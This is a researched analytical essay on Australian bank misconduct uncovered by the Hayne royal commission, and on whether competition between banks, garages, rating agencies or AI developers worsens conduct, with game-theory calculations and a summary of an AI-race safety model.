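| Westpac, flex commissions | Car dealers | Billions of dollars in loans | Ban announced in March 2017 | Capped them, then paid until the ban took effect |
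| ANZ, flex commissions | Car dealers | A $2.5 billion loan business | The same ban | Stopped about eleven months early |
| Westpac, grandfathered commissions | Advisers or clients who left the bank | $40.8 million a year | No ban yet, but public scrutiny | Stopped before the other big banks |
| Westpac, expense checks | Brokers and borrowers | Some home lending, amount unknown | Existing duty to check finances | Widened them early |
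| Commonwealth Bank, flat fee | Mortgage brokers | Up to about a third of new home loans | None expected | Abandoned |

The cases differ most clearly in who could punish the bank. Car dealers and mortgage brokers chose a lender each time they arranged a loan, so they could switch lenders the day after a bank cut their commissions. Grandfathered commissions were payments for products that advisers had already sold. An adviser might have resigned over losing them and taken clients along, but no rival could win those old sales by offering more. The expense checks fit this explanation less well, because brokers could easily have sent borrowers to a bank that asked fewer questions.

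Westpac could also calculate what it would lose by ending grandfathered commissions, and that loss did not depend on what other banks did. If it had been the only lender to stop paying flex commissions, it could have lost anything from a few dealers to most of the business. A bank may accept a known cost of $40.8 million more readily than a risk it can't estimate. Westpac could expect some public credit, too, for ending grandfathered commissions during the royal commission, and it received some.

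The approaching ban does not explain why ANZ stopped sooner than Westpac on car loans, since both banks faced the same deadline. The ban gave both less to fear from stopping early, but also an excuse to wait. ANZ may have stopped sooner because it had a smaller stake, or simply because its managers wanted to finish the change quickly.

This comparison covers only five decisions by three banks between 2016 and 2018, and Westpac made three of them. Ending grandfathered commissions had a modest, known cost and carried little risk of losing future sales, so that case cannot show which of the two conditions mattered more. The comparison does show that at least one big bank gave up income before its rivals did. It also fits the view that restraint was harder where an outside seller could take the next loan to a competitor, though with so few cases, other explanations fit too.

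### The class actions

Hayne wrote that paying flex commissions was not unlawful before the ban. ASIC had been less certain, arguing in 2017 that borrowers could probably challenge the commissions under existing law on unfair conduct. It had not tested this in court because it preferred a solution for the whole market.

Maurice Blackburn sued Westpac and its subsidiary St George Finance in July 2020 on behalf of people who had borrowed between March 2013 and October 2018. The firm gave the example of a dealer charging one buyer 6.5 per cent and another 15.15 per cent for the same model at a similar price (Simpkins, 2020, *Westpac cops car loan commission class action*). Alannah Fox, who led the case, had borrowed at 12.99 per cent. According to her lawyers, she paid $11,964 more than she would have at the base rate, and her dealer received $6,139 (Supreme Court of Victoria, 2025, *Fox v Westpac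 Banking Corporation*).

The case went to a six-week trial in late 2024, but the parties settled before the judge decided it. Westpac agreed to pay $130 million without admitting liability, and the court approved the settlement in August 2025. The settlement covered 388,073 loans, or $335 each. Only about 106,000 of those loans belonged to people who had registered, so the average payment after legal and other costs should be nearer $940. People who borrowed before 15 July 2014 will get much less, because they missed the six-year limit for the stronger claims.

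ANZ settled a similar case over loans from 2011 to 2016 for $85 million, also without admitting liability. A third case, against Macquarie Leasing, settled as well, so no court ruled on whether the commissions were lawful.

Westpac probably paid back less than it had collected. At ASIC's 2013 average of 3.6 percentage points above the base rate, a $25,000 loan over five years costs about $2,650 extra. If Westpac kept half of that, it earned roughly four times what it later paid per loan, though its cap and early repayments would narrow the gap. The risk of such claims was foreseeable before the ban. While ASIC was considering a limit on flex commissions, one lender asked it to confirm that firms within the limit would be safe from such claims.

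## What the commission said caused the misconduct

Hayne investigated more than commissions for brokers and car dealers, and fear of rivals was only a small part of his explanation for the misconduct. In his interim report, he wrote that firms had too often treated customers badly out of greed, putting quick profit ahead of "basic standards of honesty". SBS's *Key points in banking RC interim report* also says he supported this by asking how else anyone could explain firms that went on charging dead people for financial advice.

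In the final report, Hayne still thought greed was behind the advice fees, but he admitted that this explanation was too general to give much guidance on what to change. He opened the report with four observations that were more specific.

Firms throughout the industry paid bonuses and commissions for sales and profit, whether or not the sales were lawful. Customers had little power to object, because firms set the terms and customers often knew too little to choose well between products. Many relied on a go-between, such as a broker or adviser, who they thought was on their side but was paid by somebody else. The law required go-betweens to "manage" this conflict of interest, but Hayne thought that "self-interest will almost always trump duty". Firms that broke the law also escaped punishment too often. Many only had to compensate the customers they had harmed, which Hayne did not consider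 a deterrent.

The commission did not include rivalry between firms among its four causes. Those causes explain why a percentage commission harms borrowers. The lender rewards the broker for a bigger loan, and the borrower doesn't know enough to resist. The bankers' testimony about moving first explains why a bank kept paying the commission after it had recognised the harm.

### Boards, pay and profit

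Hayne placed "primary responsibility" for misconduct on the firms themselves, their boards and their senior managers, and said the rest of his report should be read in that light. One of his examples was Commonwealth Bank, whose internal auditors gave its controls against money laundering their worst rating in 2013, 2015 and 2016. When the third bad rating reached the board's audit committee, the directors accepted managers' assurances that work was under way and did not ask to see the audit report. They could probably have asked for it without losing any business to a rival. The bank later agreed to pay a $700 million penalty (Singleton and Reveley 2020, *How exceptional is Australian financial sector misconduct?*).

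After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators concerned with bankers' pay focused mainly on bonuses that encouraged people to take risks large enough to make a bank fail. APRA's rules of 2009 and 2010 followed international principles meant to prevent this. Its chairman, Wayne Byres, accepted that the principles might have been too narrow. Parliament recognised in 2012 that pay affects what financial advisers recommend, but Hayne found no sign that the regulators, Treasury or the banks considered applying the same idea to pay inside banks until several years later. Sales pressure continued even during his hearings. In the week that NAB's chief executive and chair were due to testify, a NAB employee emailed bankers urging them to sell at least five mortgages each before Christmas.

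Some people defended the emphasis on profit by saying that a company answers to its shareholders. Hayne replied that directors owe their duty to the company, and that the interests of shareholders and customers converge over a long enough period. Kevin Davis, a finance academic at the University of Melbourne, was unpersuaded. In *The Hayne Royal Commission and financial sector misbehaviour* (2019), he quoted Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, and asked whether a different kind of board might bring those interests together sooner. If Hayne is right, a bank that gave up a harmful commission when its rivals did not should eventually win back what it lost. Like Hartzer's argument about long-run profits, this works only if customers notice how the bank treats them.

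### A regulator that negotiated

Hayne wrote that when ASIC learned of misconduct, its first question seemed to be "How can this be resolved by agreement?" Reaching agreement could take years. In December 2014, a NAB subsidiary reported a serious breach over advice fees. NAB then made repeated proposals for repaying customers, and ASIC kept rejecting them. In May 2018, ASIC told the bank that its latest offer was a retreat from the earlier ones. They agreed that September on how to repay some of the customers, but were still arguing about others in November.

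Even a successful negotiation could leave a firm better off for having broken the law. Suppose a firm wrongly takes $100 from each of 1,000 customers, and ASIC later persuades it to repay the 600 it can identify. The firm keeps the $40,000 it took from the other 400. Hayne also said that putting a breach right may cost a firm much less than it gained. He did not think ASIC's workload excused the regulator, although it administered 11 sets of laws, one of which had nearly tripled in length since 1981. ASIC accepted that it should start by asking "Why not litigate?"

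Davis thought that prosecuting more often could make managers keep quiet about misconduct, for fear of ending up in court. Regulators depend on firms to report themselves because many victims of financial misconduct never find out that they are victims. The danger is real, but Hayne found that large firms had repeatedly failed to report breaches on time under the lenient approach, so leniency had not led to much candour.

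### Fees for advice nobody gave

Clients who consulted a financial adviser often agreed to pay for continuing advice as well. The promised service could be as little as one conversation a year, or the offer of one. The adviser's firm took the fee automatically from the client's investments, often from retirement savings, and clients would notice it only if they read their statements closely. Firms had systems to record the fees but, Hayne wrote, none to ensure that anyone did the work.

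Sometimes nobody could have provided the service clients were charged for, because the adviser had moved on or the client had left or died. Where a firm's records showed no adviser for a client, the firm kept the fee for itself.

In August 2016 the estimated compensation was $178 million, for about 200,000 customers. Two years later the estimate was about $850 million, and ASIC's deputy chair said he would not be surprised if it passed $1 billion. The four big banks and AMP, a large wealth manager, had to pay it. AMP expected to pay $359.7 million, more than a third of the continuing advice fees it had received in ten years.

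Fees charged to the dead probably made up little of this. The commission heard in April 2018 that Count Financial, a Commonwealth Bank business, had charged such fees. Other firms then checked their own records, apparently for the first time. NAB found that it had also charged fees to dead customers, and AMP found that it had kept $1.3 million in insurance premiums from 4,645 customers who had died.

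NAB's chief executive, Andrew Thorburn, blamed poor systems and carelessness, and called the fees "just professional negligence". Hayne suggested to him that this meant NAB had ended up with the money by accident, and Thorburn said he couldn't disagree. Hayne rejected the explanation because the sums were too large and the practice had gone on for too many years at too many firms. Honest mistakes should also have sometimes favoured the client. In November 2018 he told ASIC that, besides a firm it was already examining, at least two others might have committed the offence of dishonest conduct, which carried up to ten years in prison for an individual.

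If AMP had stopped charging clients who had no adviser, it would have lost the fees, but those clients would have had no new reason to leave, and no competitor could have won them over by charging them for no service. All five companies took such fees, but that does not show that any of them had to, because each could profit from the fees whatever the others did.

Competition for advisers may have contributed to the misconduct. AMP promised advisers who wanted to leave the business that it would buy their client lists for a multiple of each list's yearly income. If the multiple was three, a client who paid $1,000 a year for no service added $3,000 to the price. A firm that removed such clients from the lists might have lost advisers to a firm that didn't. This could explain some lax checking, but it cannot explain the fees that firms kept when there was no adviser to lose.

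### Insurance that customers could not claim on

Commonwealth Bank sold a policy called CreditCard Plus, which was meant to help cardholders with repayments if, for example, they lost their jobs. ASIC had made ten recommendations in 2011 to reduce the mis-selling of this kind of insurance, and in late 2014 it told Comyn, then head of the retail bank, about its concerns. Insurance News reported that an internal audit in 2015 found that about 64,000 customers had bought the policy but could not claim its benefits because they were not employed.

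Comyn recommended suspending sales of the insurance when he met Narev, the chief executive, on 28 May 2015. His notes of the meeting, described in Euromoney's *Australia banking*, end with "Temper your sense of justice", which he said was Narev's advice. Comyn told the commission that he raised the matter three times. By his account, Narev thought that the insurance was still relevant to customers and that the bank could improve it.

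The bank went on selling the policy for almost three more years. In March 2018, about a week before the commission questioned its head of home lending, it announced an end to sales and $16 million in refunds. The New Daily (2018) reported that the bank had also applied to keep internal documents about its add-on insurance from becoming public. Comyn said at the time that the bank had found it hard to keep the product simple while selling it only to the right people. ASIC's *CBA pleads guilty to criminal charges for mis-selling consumer credit insurance* (2021) records that the bank admitted 30 charges of making false or misleading statements to 165 customers between 2011 and 2015 about this policy and a similar one for loans.

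This account favours Comyn, and he is its source. Insurance Journal (2018) described him as pinning the blame on his predecessor, but the retail bank was Comyn's own division. His notes are better evidence than his memory three years later, but they also give only his side.

Narev and Comyn also argued about broker commissions. In 2017 Narev warned that NAB and ANZ could win over the brokers if Commonwealth Bank cut their pay. By contrast, Narev's objections in 2015, as Comyn described them, were about the insurance product. Comyn proposed that Commonwealth Bank stop selling it, without making it a condition that other banks do the same. An unemployed customer whom Commonwealth Bank refused to insure would hardly have moved to another bank to buy an equally useless policy.

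Two public inquiries in 2018 found that banks did not compete hard on the price of credit. This counts against the idea that rivalry contributed indirectly to the misconduct by making banks depend on insurance income to keep their credit card prices low. If banks had competed hard on price, a bank that gave up the insurance might have had to charge more for its cards and lost customers.

### Weak competition for borrowers, strong competition for brokers

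While Hayne was investigating misconduct, the Productivity Commission was examining competition in the financial system. Its draft finding, quoted in Banking Day's *Productivity Commission takes aim at banks, brokers and NPP*, was that price tension was "rarely evident" in home loans and credit cards. Its chairman, Peter Harris, said the last period of fierce competition had been in the early 2000s. One reason for the weak competition was that banks published benchmark rates that did not match what they charged, so borrowers could miss a better deal. Brokers had no legal duty of care requiring them to point one out.

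Brokers had once forced lenders to compete on price, but according to the Productivity Commission's *Competition in the Australian financial system*, they had since become "part of the banking establishment", and their fees and trail commissions had no evident link to the customer's interests. The Productivity Commission wanted to ban trail commissions and legally require everyone who arranged home loans to act in the borrower's best interests. It also thought that regulators had put the stability of the banks first since the financial crisis, with nobody at their meetings to argue for competition. It proposed giving that job to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition law.

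The ACCC had investigated home loan prices and found that the big four mainly watched each other when setting rates. Its chairman, Rod Sims, called them a "cozy oligopoly" that only more competition could break open, according to MLex's *Australian banks dodge bullet as industry probe sidesteps competition concerns*. Hayne said little about competition. He wrote that competition in parts of the industry "is not always strong and has not prevented the misconduct", and declined to comment on the proposed role for the ACCC because it fell outside his terms of reference.

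The bankers and the two competition inquiries seem to disagree because they were describing competition for different people. Comyn and Westpac's Phillip Godkin feared that a bank that cut its commissions to brokers would quickly lose business, while the inquiries found that banks were hardly competing for borrowers. Borrowers had trouble comparing interest rates, but brokers knew what each lender paid them. A bank could therefore lose many brokers by lowering its commission, even though it might gain few borrowers by lowering its interest rate.

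Weak competition for borrowers may even have strengthened competition for brokers. Suppose a bank earns $3,000 over the life of a loan, before paying the broker. It can barely afford an upfront commission of $2,700, and the ongoing trail commission would soon make the loan unprofitable. If borrowers don't shop around and the bank can earn $15,000 on the same loan, it and its rivals can all pay the broker generously and still have a strong reason to want the business. More lenders might not have helped, since each would have been another bidder for the same brokers.

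The four banks watch each other closely, but they seem to have found it easier to raise interest rates together than to cut broker commissions together, even though both moves would have made them all more money. This is probably because cutting commissions first was riskier than raising rates first. Singleton and Reveley mention how reluctant Australians are to switch banks, so a lender that raises its rate can wait for the others to follow without losing many borrowers. A lender that cut its commission might have lost brokers before the others followed. Smaller lenders with few branches also had a strong reason to keep their commissions up and take on those brokers.

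### The causes Hayne left alone

Davis thought Hayne dealt only with "proximate" causes, such as bad pay schemes, gaps in the law and weak enforcement. Hayne repeatedly blamed the pursuit of profit, but his recommendations left it unchanged. Davis therefore expected the misconduct to return in other forms. He attributed this narrow focus to Hayne's limited terms of reference and short timetable.

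Part of Davis's complaint was about fairness. At the first hearing, Hayne suggested that a financial product is fair if it performs as customers expect or have been led to believe. By that test, a bank treats borrowers unfairly if it misleads them, but not if it sells them a sound loan at a price that gives the bank most of the benefit. The commission therefore didn't scrutinize high bank profits, although Davis thought they accounted for much of the public's anger. He doubted, however, that more competition would make banks behave better, because customers often can't judge a financial product even after buying it. A firm that cuts quality or ethical standards may then beat its competitors.

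Davis also noted that Hayne's inquiry exposed no misconduct at mutual and cooperative lenders, which their customers own, and relatively little at not-for-profit retirement funds. Mutuals have to compete with the big banks for borrowers but have no outside shareholders to pay, so if competition alone drove firms to mistreat people, mutuals should have done it too. This suggests that profit was the deeper cause, though the evidence is weak because mutuals are small and Hayne chose which cases to examine.

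Singleton and Reveley objected that Hayne had hardly looked abroad. British lenders sold payment protection insurance, the equivalent of CreditCard Plus, and consumers held more than 20 million policies in 2006. As in Australia, some buyers could never have claimed on their policies. At Wells Fargo in the United States, staff under pressure to sell opened more than two million accounts in existing customers' names, usually without asking them. Barclays and other international banks manipulated LIBOR, an interest rate that affected trillions of dollars of lending. Australian banks made few of the risky mortgage loans that helped cause the 2008 crisis. Singleton and Reveley concluded that Australian misconduct was "unremarkable by international standards", and worried that Hayne's silence on this would encourage an old Australian habit of treating bankers as villains.

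Comparing famous scandals cannot show how often banks in each country cheat their customers. Davis, who also doubted that Australia was worse than other countries, acknowledged that no simple measure exists. But the comparison counts against any explanation that relies on something peculiar to Australia, such as the dominance of its four big banks. It cannot separate the effect of seeking profit from the effect of rivalry, because British and American banks were subject to both.

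### Explanation and excuse

Hayne accepted the banks' claim that rivals would have taken their business, both for car-dealer commissions and for Comyn's abandoned flat fee. He still held that people who engaged in misconduct were responsible for what they did, and that the threat of losing business did not excuse them. Compliance with the law, he wrote, "is not a matter of choice", so a firm could not defend a breach by pointing out that its competitors were doing the same.

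Competitive pressure is strongest as an excuse where the payment was lawful, as most commissions were. Even then, it excuses a bank only for not taking steps that would have lost it business. It might excuse Commonwealth Bank for not cutting its commissions unless other banks did too, but hardly for keeping its case against them confidential.

The right remedy also depends on whether rivalry caused the misconduct. If each bank is afraid to be the first to stop, a law that binds every bank at once removes that fear. The firms that charged for advice they never gave had no such fear. Hayne thought their conduct might already be a crime under existing law, and he wanted ASIC to consider taking them to court.

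## When competition makes conduct worse: a model and the measurements

Hayne did not estimate how much business Commonwealth Bank would have lost by cutting broker pay before its rivals did, but the figures in the bank's 2017 plan can be used to calculate how much business it could have lost before the cut stopped paying for itself. Researchers have measured how the conduct of firms in other markets changes when they gain competitors. The effects they found are mostly small, and one is disputed.

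### How much business a bank could afford to lose

With slight rounding, the bank planned to pay a broker $2,310 for an average loan instead of $6,600, which would have saved it $4,290. Let *m* be the bank's profit on each broker loan at the old rate, and let *d* be the share of those loans that would go to rivals if it moved alone. The bank would keep a share 1 − *d* of its loans and earn *m* + 4,290 on each, so moving alone pays if

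(1 − *d*)(*m* + 4,290) ≥ *m*

and therefore if *d* is no more than 4,290 / (*m* + 4,290).

Suppose *m* is $10,000, an invented figure. The limit is then 30 per cent. With 1,000 broker loans, the bank earns $10 million before the change. If it loses 250 loans by moving alone, it earns $10.7 million on the other 750. If it loses 400, it earns $8.6 million.

The limit depends heavily on the invented profit figure. It rises to 46 per cent if the bank earns $5,000 a loan and falls to 18 per cent if it earns $20,000. A bank with high margins loses more profit each time a broker takes a loan elsewhere, so a saving of $4,290 offsets less of that loss. Weak competition for borrowers keeps margins high and therefore makes it harder for a bank to cut commissions first.

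Comyn's fear of a large loss was plausible on these numbers. One lender's sales had more than quadrupled when it temporarily raised its commission, so Commonwealth Bank could easily have lost over 30 per cent of its broker loans if it had cut commission by 65 per cent. But that is a guess, and the bank could only have found out by making the cut.

The formula leaves out several things that mattered. It treats every lost loan as gone for good, although some borrowers would have gone to a branch instead, where the bank earned a higher margin. It omits the transition payments that Comyn planned for good brokers. Some of the saving was almost certainly on trail commission, so the bank would have waited years for that part while losing sales immediately. The formula also assumes that rivals keep their own commissions unchanged, that the change attracts no new borrowers, and that managers care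 only about profit.

If every bank makes the change, none loses loans to another and each earns $4,290 more per loan, a 43 per cent increase on the invented profit of $10,000. That gain alone could make a bank want a common rule, as the brokers suspected. Strong competition for borrowers would eventually have led banks to pass the saving on through cheaper loans, but the inquiries of 2018 gave little reason to expect that.

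### Would the others have followed?

Narev called the banks' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each bank does better by keeping the commission whatever the others do. In an *assurance game*, a bank also does worse by giving up the commission alone, but it would gladly give it up if it were sure that the others would too.

The same numbers can produce either game. A hypothetical market has two equal banks, each with 1,000 broker loans and a profit of $10,000 per loan. If only one bank switches to the flat fee, it loses some of its loans to the other.

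| What Bank A and its rival pay brokers | Bank A's profit if a lone mover loses 35% of its loans | Bank A's profit if a lone mover loses 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay commission | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Only Bank A pays the flat fee | $9.3 million | $7.1 million |
| Only Bank A pays commission | $13.5 million | $15.0 million |
| Both pay the flat fee | $14.3 million | $14.3 million |

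If a bank that switches to the flat fee alone loses 35 per cent of its loans, Bank A does best when both banks pay the flat fee. It would willingly follow its rival, so this is an assurance game. If the bank that switches alone loses half its loans, Bank A would rather keep the commission and take its rival's brokers. Its rival would too, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the loss exceeds about 43 per cent.

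More lenders make the prisoner's dilemma more likely, because a single holdout can attract brokers from all the others. With four equal banks, if three moved and each lost 35 per cent of its loans to the holdout, the holdout would earn $20.5 million. To earn that, it would need to handle twice its usual number of loans, but even part of the gain would make holding out better than joining the others.

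Most of the bankers' testimony, including Huggins's and Godkin's explanations of why their banks could not stop alone, fits both games. The emails between Comyn and Narev are more useful for telling the games apart. Comyn at first thought that other lenders would follow guidance from ASIC even if it had no legal force. That suggests an assurance game, since such guidance can help each bank predict what the others are likely to do but can't stop a bank from profiting by ignoring it. Narev expected NAB and ANZ to use the opportunity to win over brokers, so his name for the problem correctly described what he feared. By the time Comyn dropped his plan, his view was close to Narev's.

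They may both have been partly right, because lenders differed. Commonwealth Bank had good reason to pay brokers a flat fee if every other lender did, while a small lender with few branches had good reason to hold out. Lenders did give up volume bonuses together without a law, as one would expect in an assurance game, but brokers had much less to lose from that than from a flat fee.

### Repeated dealing and visible harm

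Banks repeatedly decide what to pay brokers. When the same players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, and this can lead them to cooperate. In the example where a lone mover loses half its loans, suppose both banks have adopted the flat fee and one goes back to commission. It earns an extra $0.7 million in the first year. If the other bank then goes back as well, each earns $4.3 million a year less than it would have under the flat fee, so a bank that looks even two years ahead should keep the flat fee.

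The threat to resume paying commission is a *conditional commitment*, a promise of restraint that lapses or may be loosened if rivals do not do the same. It works best if banks can quickly see what their rivals pay, and in this market brokers always knew. It works less well with many lenders, because the large banks could have punished a small lender that kept paying only by bringing the commission back for everybody. Repetition also does not get restraint started, because no bank gains by stopping while it expects the others to go on paying commission.

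Customers can reduce the first-mover disadvantage if they notice the harm and care about it. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) call consumers socially responsible if they buy less from a supplier that makes an immoral choice. Few borrowers could do this because they didn't know what their brokers earned. If more had known, and the flat fee had brought Commonwealth Bank new loans equal to a tenth of its broker loans, the bank could have lost 40 per cent of its broker loans, instead of 30 per cent, before moving alone left it worse off.

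Being able to see the harm helps much less when the person choosing the firm benefits from it, as a broker does from a high commission. The two best-known studies of competition and misconduct in real markets are about customers who benefit in much the same way.

### Garages, bond ratings and experiments

Cars in New York State must pass a regular emissions test, usually at a private garage. The state fixes the price, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can pass a car that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 facilities. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and they could also take their repairs elsewhere. Repairs were worth far more than a test, which cost $27 in and around New York City and $11 in the rest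 of the state.

For each garage, the researchers counted the other testing facilities within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. They adjusted for the neighbourhood and for each car's model, age and mileage. Each additional facility nearby was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so this difference is equivalent to about one in 80 failures becoming a pass.

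Garages in crowded areas might have passed more cars for some reason other than competition. To check this, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 facilities that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. The estimates imply that pass rates at these facilities fell by about 0.8 percentage points per neighbour, which competition doesn't explain. Fleets in crowded areas probably differed from other fleets in ways the researchers did not observe, which makes the comparison a weaker check.

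Better evidence comes from a rule that made cheating easier on older cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the car has checked its own systems. Cars from model year 2000 or earlier could pass with two of these indicators unset, while newer cars were allowed only one. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. This is what one would expect if competition encouraged cheating, although older cars also fail more often, which gave garages more chances to be lenient. Competition also had no clear effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

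New garages reacted most strongly to competition. With no rival close by, a garage in its first year was stricter than an established one. But each extra rival raised its pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for established garages. On these figures, a new garage became more lenient than an established one once it had five close rivals. A small lender trying to win brokers from the big banks would have had a similar motive to pay generous commissions.

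Bennett and colleagues estimate that nearby competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes in four years, which is probably a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed, though most of those studies were from other places and all were of an older test that was easier to manipulate. At those rates, there would have been between half a million and two million false passes here, and nearby rivals would account for at most 8 per cent of them. The real share could be higher, because the newer test is harder to cheat on and drivers can travel more than two blocks to find an easy garage. Bennett and colleagues also warn that their results don't definitively prove cause and effect, since garages don't open in random places.

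Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate them, and investors use the rating for free to judge whether the company will repay its debts. The company wants a high rating, while investors want an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated this business when a third agency, Fitch, began to grow. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

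Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study how competition affected the ratings that the two older agencies gave. When Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, about one firm in five received a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A minus. The estimate fell to one firm in nine when they compared each firm with itself over time and adjusted for its finances, and the statistical evidence weakened. For individual bonds, the estimate was only about one in 17.

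The ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. Where Fitch had a small share, firms with a low, "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with a higher, "investment grade" rating. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch had simply grown in booming industries. Defaults also seemed no harder to predict where Fitch had a large share, since the firms' accounts predicted them as well there as elsewhere.

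Becker and Milbourn argue that a rating agency protects its reputation because a good name brings future profits, so it has less reason to be careful when competition reduces those profits. Investors are also slow to discover a bad rating, because many bonds run for 10 or 20 years. Competition seems to have had the opposite effect on stock analysts. Becker and Milbourn cite research by Hong and Kacperczyk, who found that it improved analysts' work. The investors who use that work pay for it indirectly and soon learn whether a short-term forecast was right, which helps to explain the difference.

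Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the finding on bond ratings. Using the same measure of competition, they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had already allowed for differences that stay constant, so the disagreement is probably about changes within industries that affected both Fitch's growth and the ratings. The garage study is therefore stronger evidence than the ratings study that competition can worsen conduct.

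Researchers can assign competition at random in an experiment, which nobody did for the garages or rating agencies. For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design an online experiment comparing competitors with non-competitors, and then randomly divided 18,123 participants among the designs. In one design, people earned £0.10 for every puzzle they said they had solved, so they could cheat by exaggerating. In the competitive version, they also won £0.70 if they reported more than another participant. In another design, the competitors first tried to win a £10 prize in a tedious task, and then everyone decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

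Overall, competition made people behave slightly worse, by about 0.085 standard deviations. A randomly chosen competitor would have behaved worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 times in 100. The results varied widely between designs. Given the spread that Huber and colleagues report, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The half of the experiments that other teams had rated more highly showed no clear effect.

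We can learn little from these experiments about the banks' excuse that bad conduct won business. In 19 of the 45 designs, the moral choice had no influence on who won, as in the charity experiment. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between these designs and the rest, but they had too few of each to be sure. The participants were also strangers playing for small sums, and none ran a company that could lose a third of its sales.

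### Does competition corrupt firms or discipline them?

Huber and colleagues note that Adam Smith thought markets would civilise people, while Karl Marx and Thorstein Veblen expected them to encourage dishonesty. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) offers a version of the pessimistic view that does not depend on greed. Suppose a factory owner dislikes child labour and will give up some income to avoid it. If a rival hires children because they are cheaper and lowers its prices, the owner has to match those prices. The factory's income falls, and a poorer owner is less willing to give up income to avoid child labour. Eventually the owner hires children too or goes out of business.

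The argument applies only to conduct that helps a firm compete. Shleifer illustrates this with bribery. An importer who bribes an official to lower a tariff has lower costs than an honest importer, so other importers come under pressure to pay bribes too. When an official demands a bribe for a permit the firm was already entitled to, the bribe only adds to the firm's costs, and competition between firms does not spread the practice.

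Broker commissions fit Shleifer's argument because they brought in loans. They resemble his example of universities that take on commercial work to pay for the staff and buildings that attract good students. The argument does not cover the fees for advice that nobody gave, because those fees won the firms no customers.

He also thought that firms with comfortable profits could better afford to be ethical. Protesters may persuade Nike, whose brand lets it charge more, to avoid child labour, but they have little hope with a subcontractor that is struggling to survive. By this reasoning, the four big Australian banks should have been fairly easy to persuade. The calculation for a single bank gave the opposite result, because a bank with high margins gives up more profit on each loan it loses. The two arguments are compatible, because a rich bank can survive a loss that would ruin a poor one.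 But it will accept the loss only if its managers or owners care about something besides profit, and Hayne found little evidence that they did.

The more hopeful view is that competition disciplines firms, because customers can leave one that treats them badly. Becker and Milbourn cite a model by Hörner in which this possibility forces a firm to guard its reputation. Shleifer was not convinced by such long-run pressure. He argued that most shoppers want cheap shoes today, and that a firm that refuses to hire children may close before public opinion can help it. Thanassoulis (2022) takes a position between the two. In his model, markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if, for example, firms respond to new competitors by specialising in a niche, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional reaction.

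Much of this disagreement arises because the person who chooses a firm is not always the one it might harm. Investors who rely on a bad stock analyst lose money and can stop using that analyst. But a driver gains from an easy emissions test, a company from a generous bond rating, and a mortgage broker from a high commission. When the person choosing gains from conduct that harms others, extra competition is more likely to make conduct worse.

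Shleifer nevertheless expected competition to improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer societies spend more on ethical behaviour, both through their governments and through what people buy. He supported this argument with examples but did not measure any effect. The argument also concerns whole countries over long periods, so it would not have helped Comyn decide what to pay brokers in 2017.

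### Models of a race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applies similar reasoning to teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses how much safety *s* to aim for, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

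A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability µ measures how much skill matters relative to skimping on safety. When µ is high, skimping gives a team little advantage.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, and each team wins one time in *n*. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = µ / (*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, they take fewer precautions when there are more of them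 or when they dislike each other more.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. The table gives the risk of disaster from their formulas for *e* = 1 and µ = 2. These values illustrate the model and are not predictions about real laboratories.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
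|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous here because teams can see when a risk is worth taking. A team that learns it is weak can win only by cutting corners, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut corners to stay ahead. Less enmity makes the race safer. If *e* falls from 1 to 0.5 for five teams that know nothing, the risk drops from 60 to 20 per cent.

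Adding teams can make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. When enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can also be safer if every team's capability is public than if each team knows only its own.

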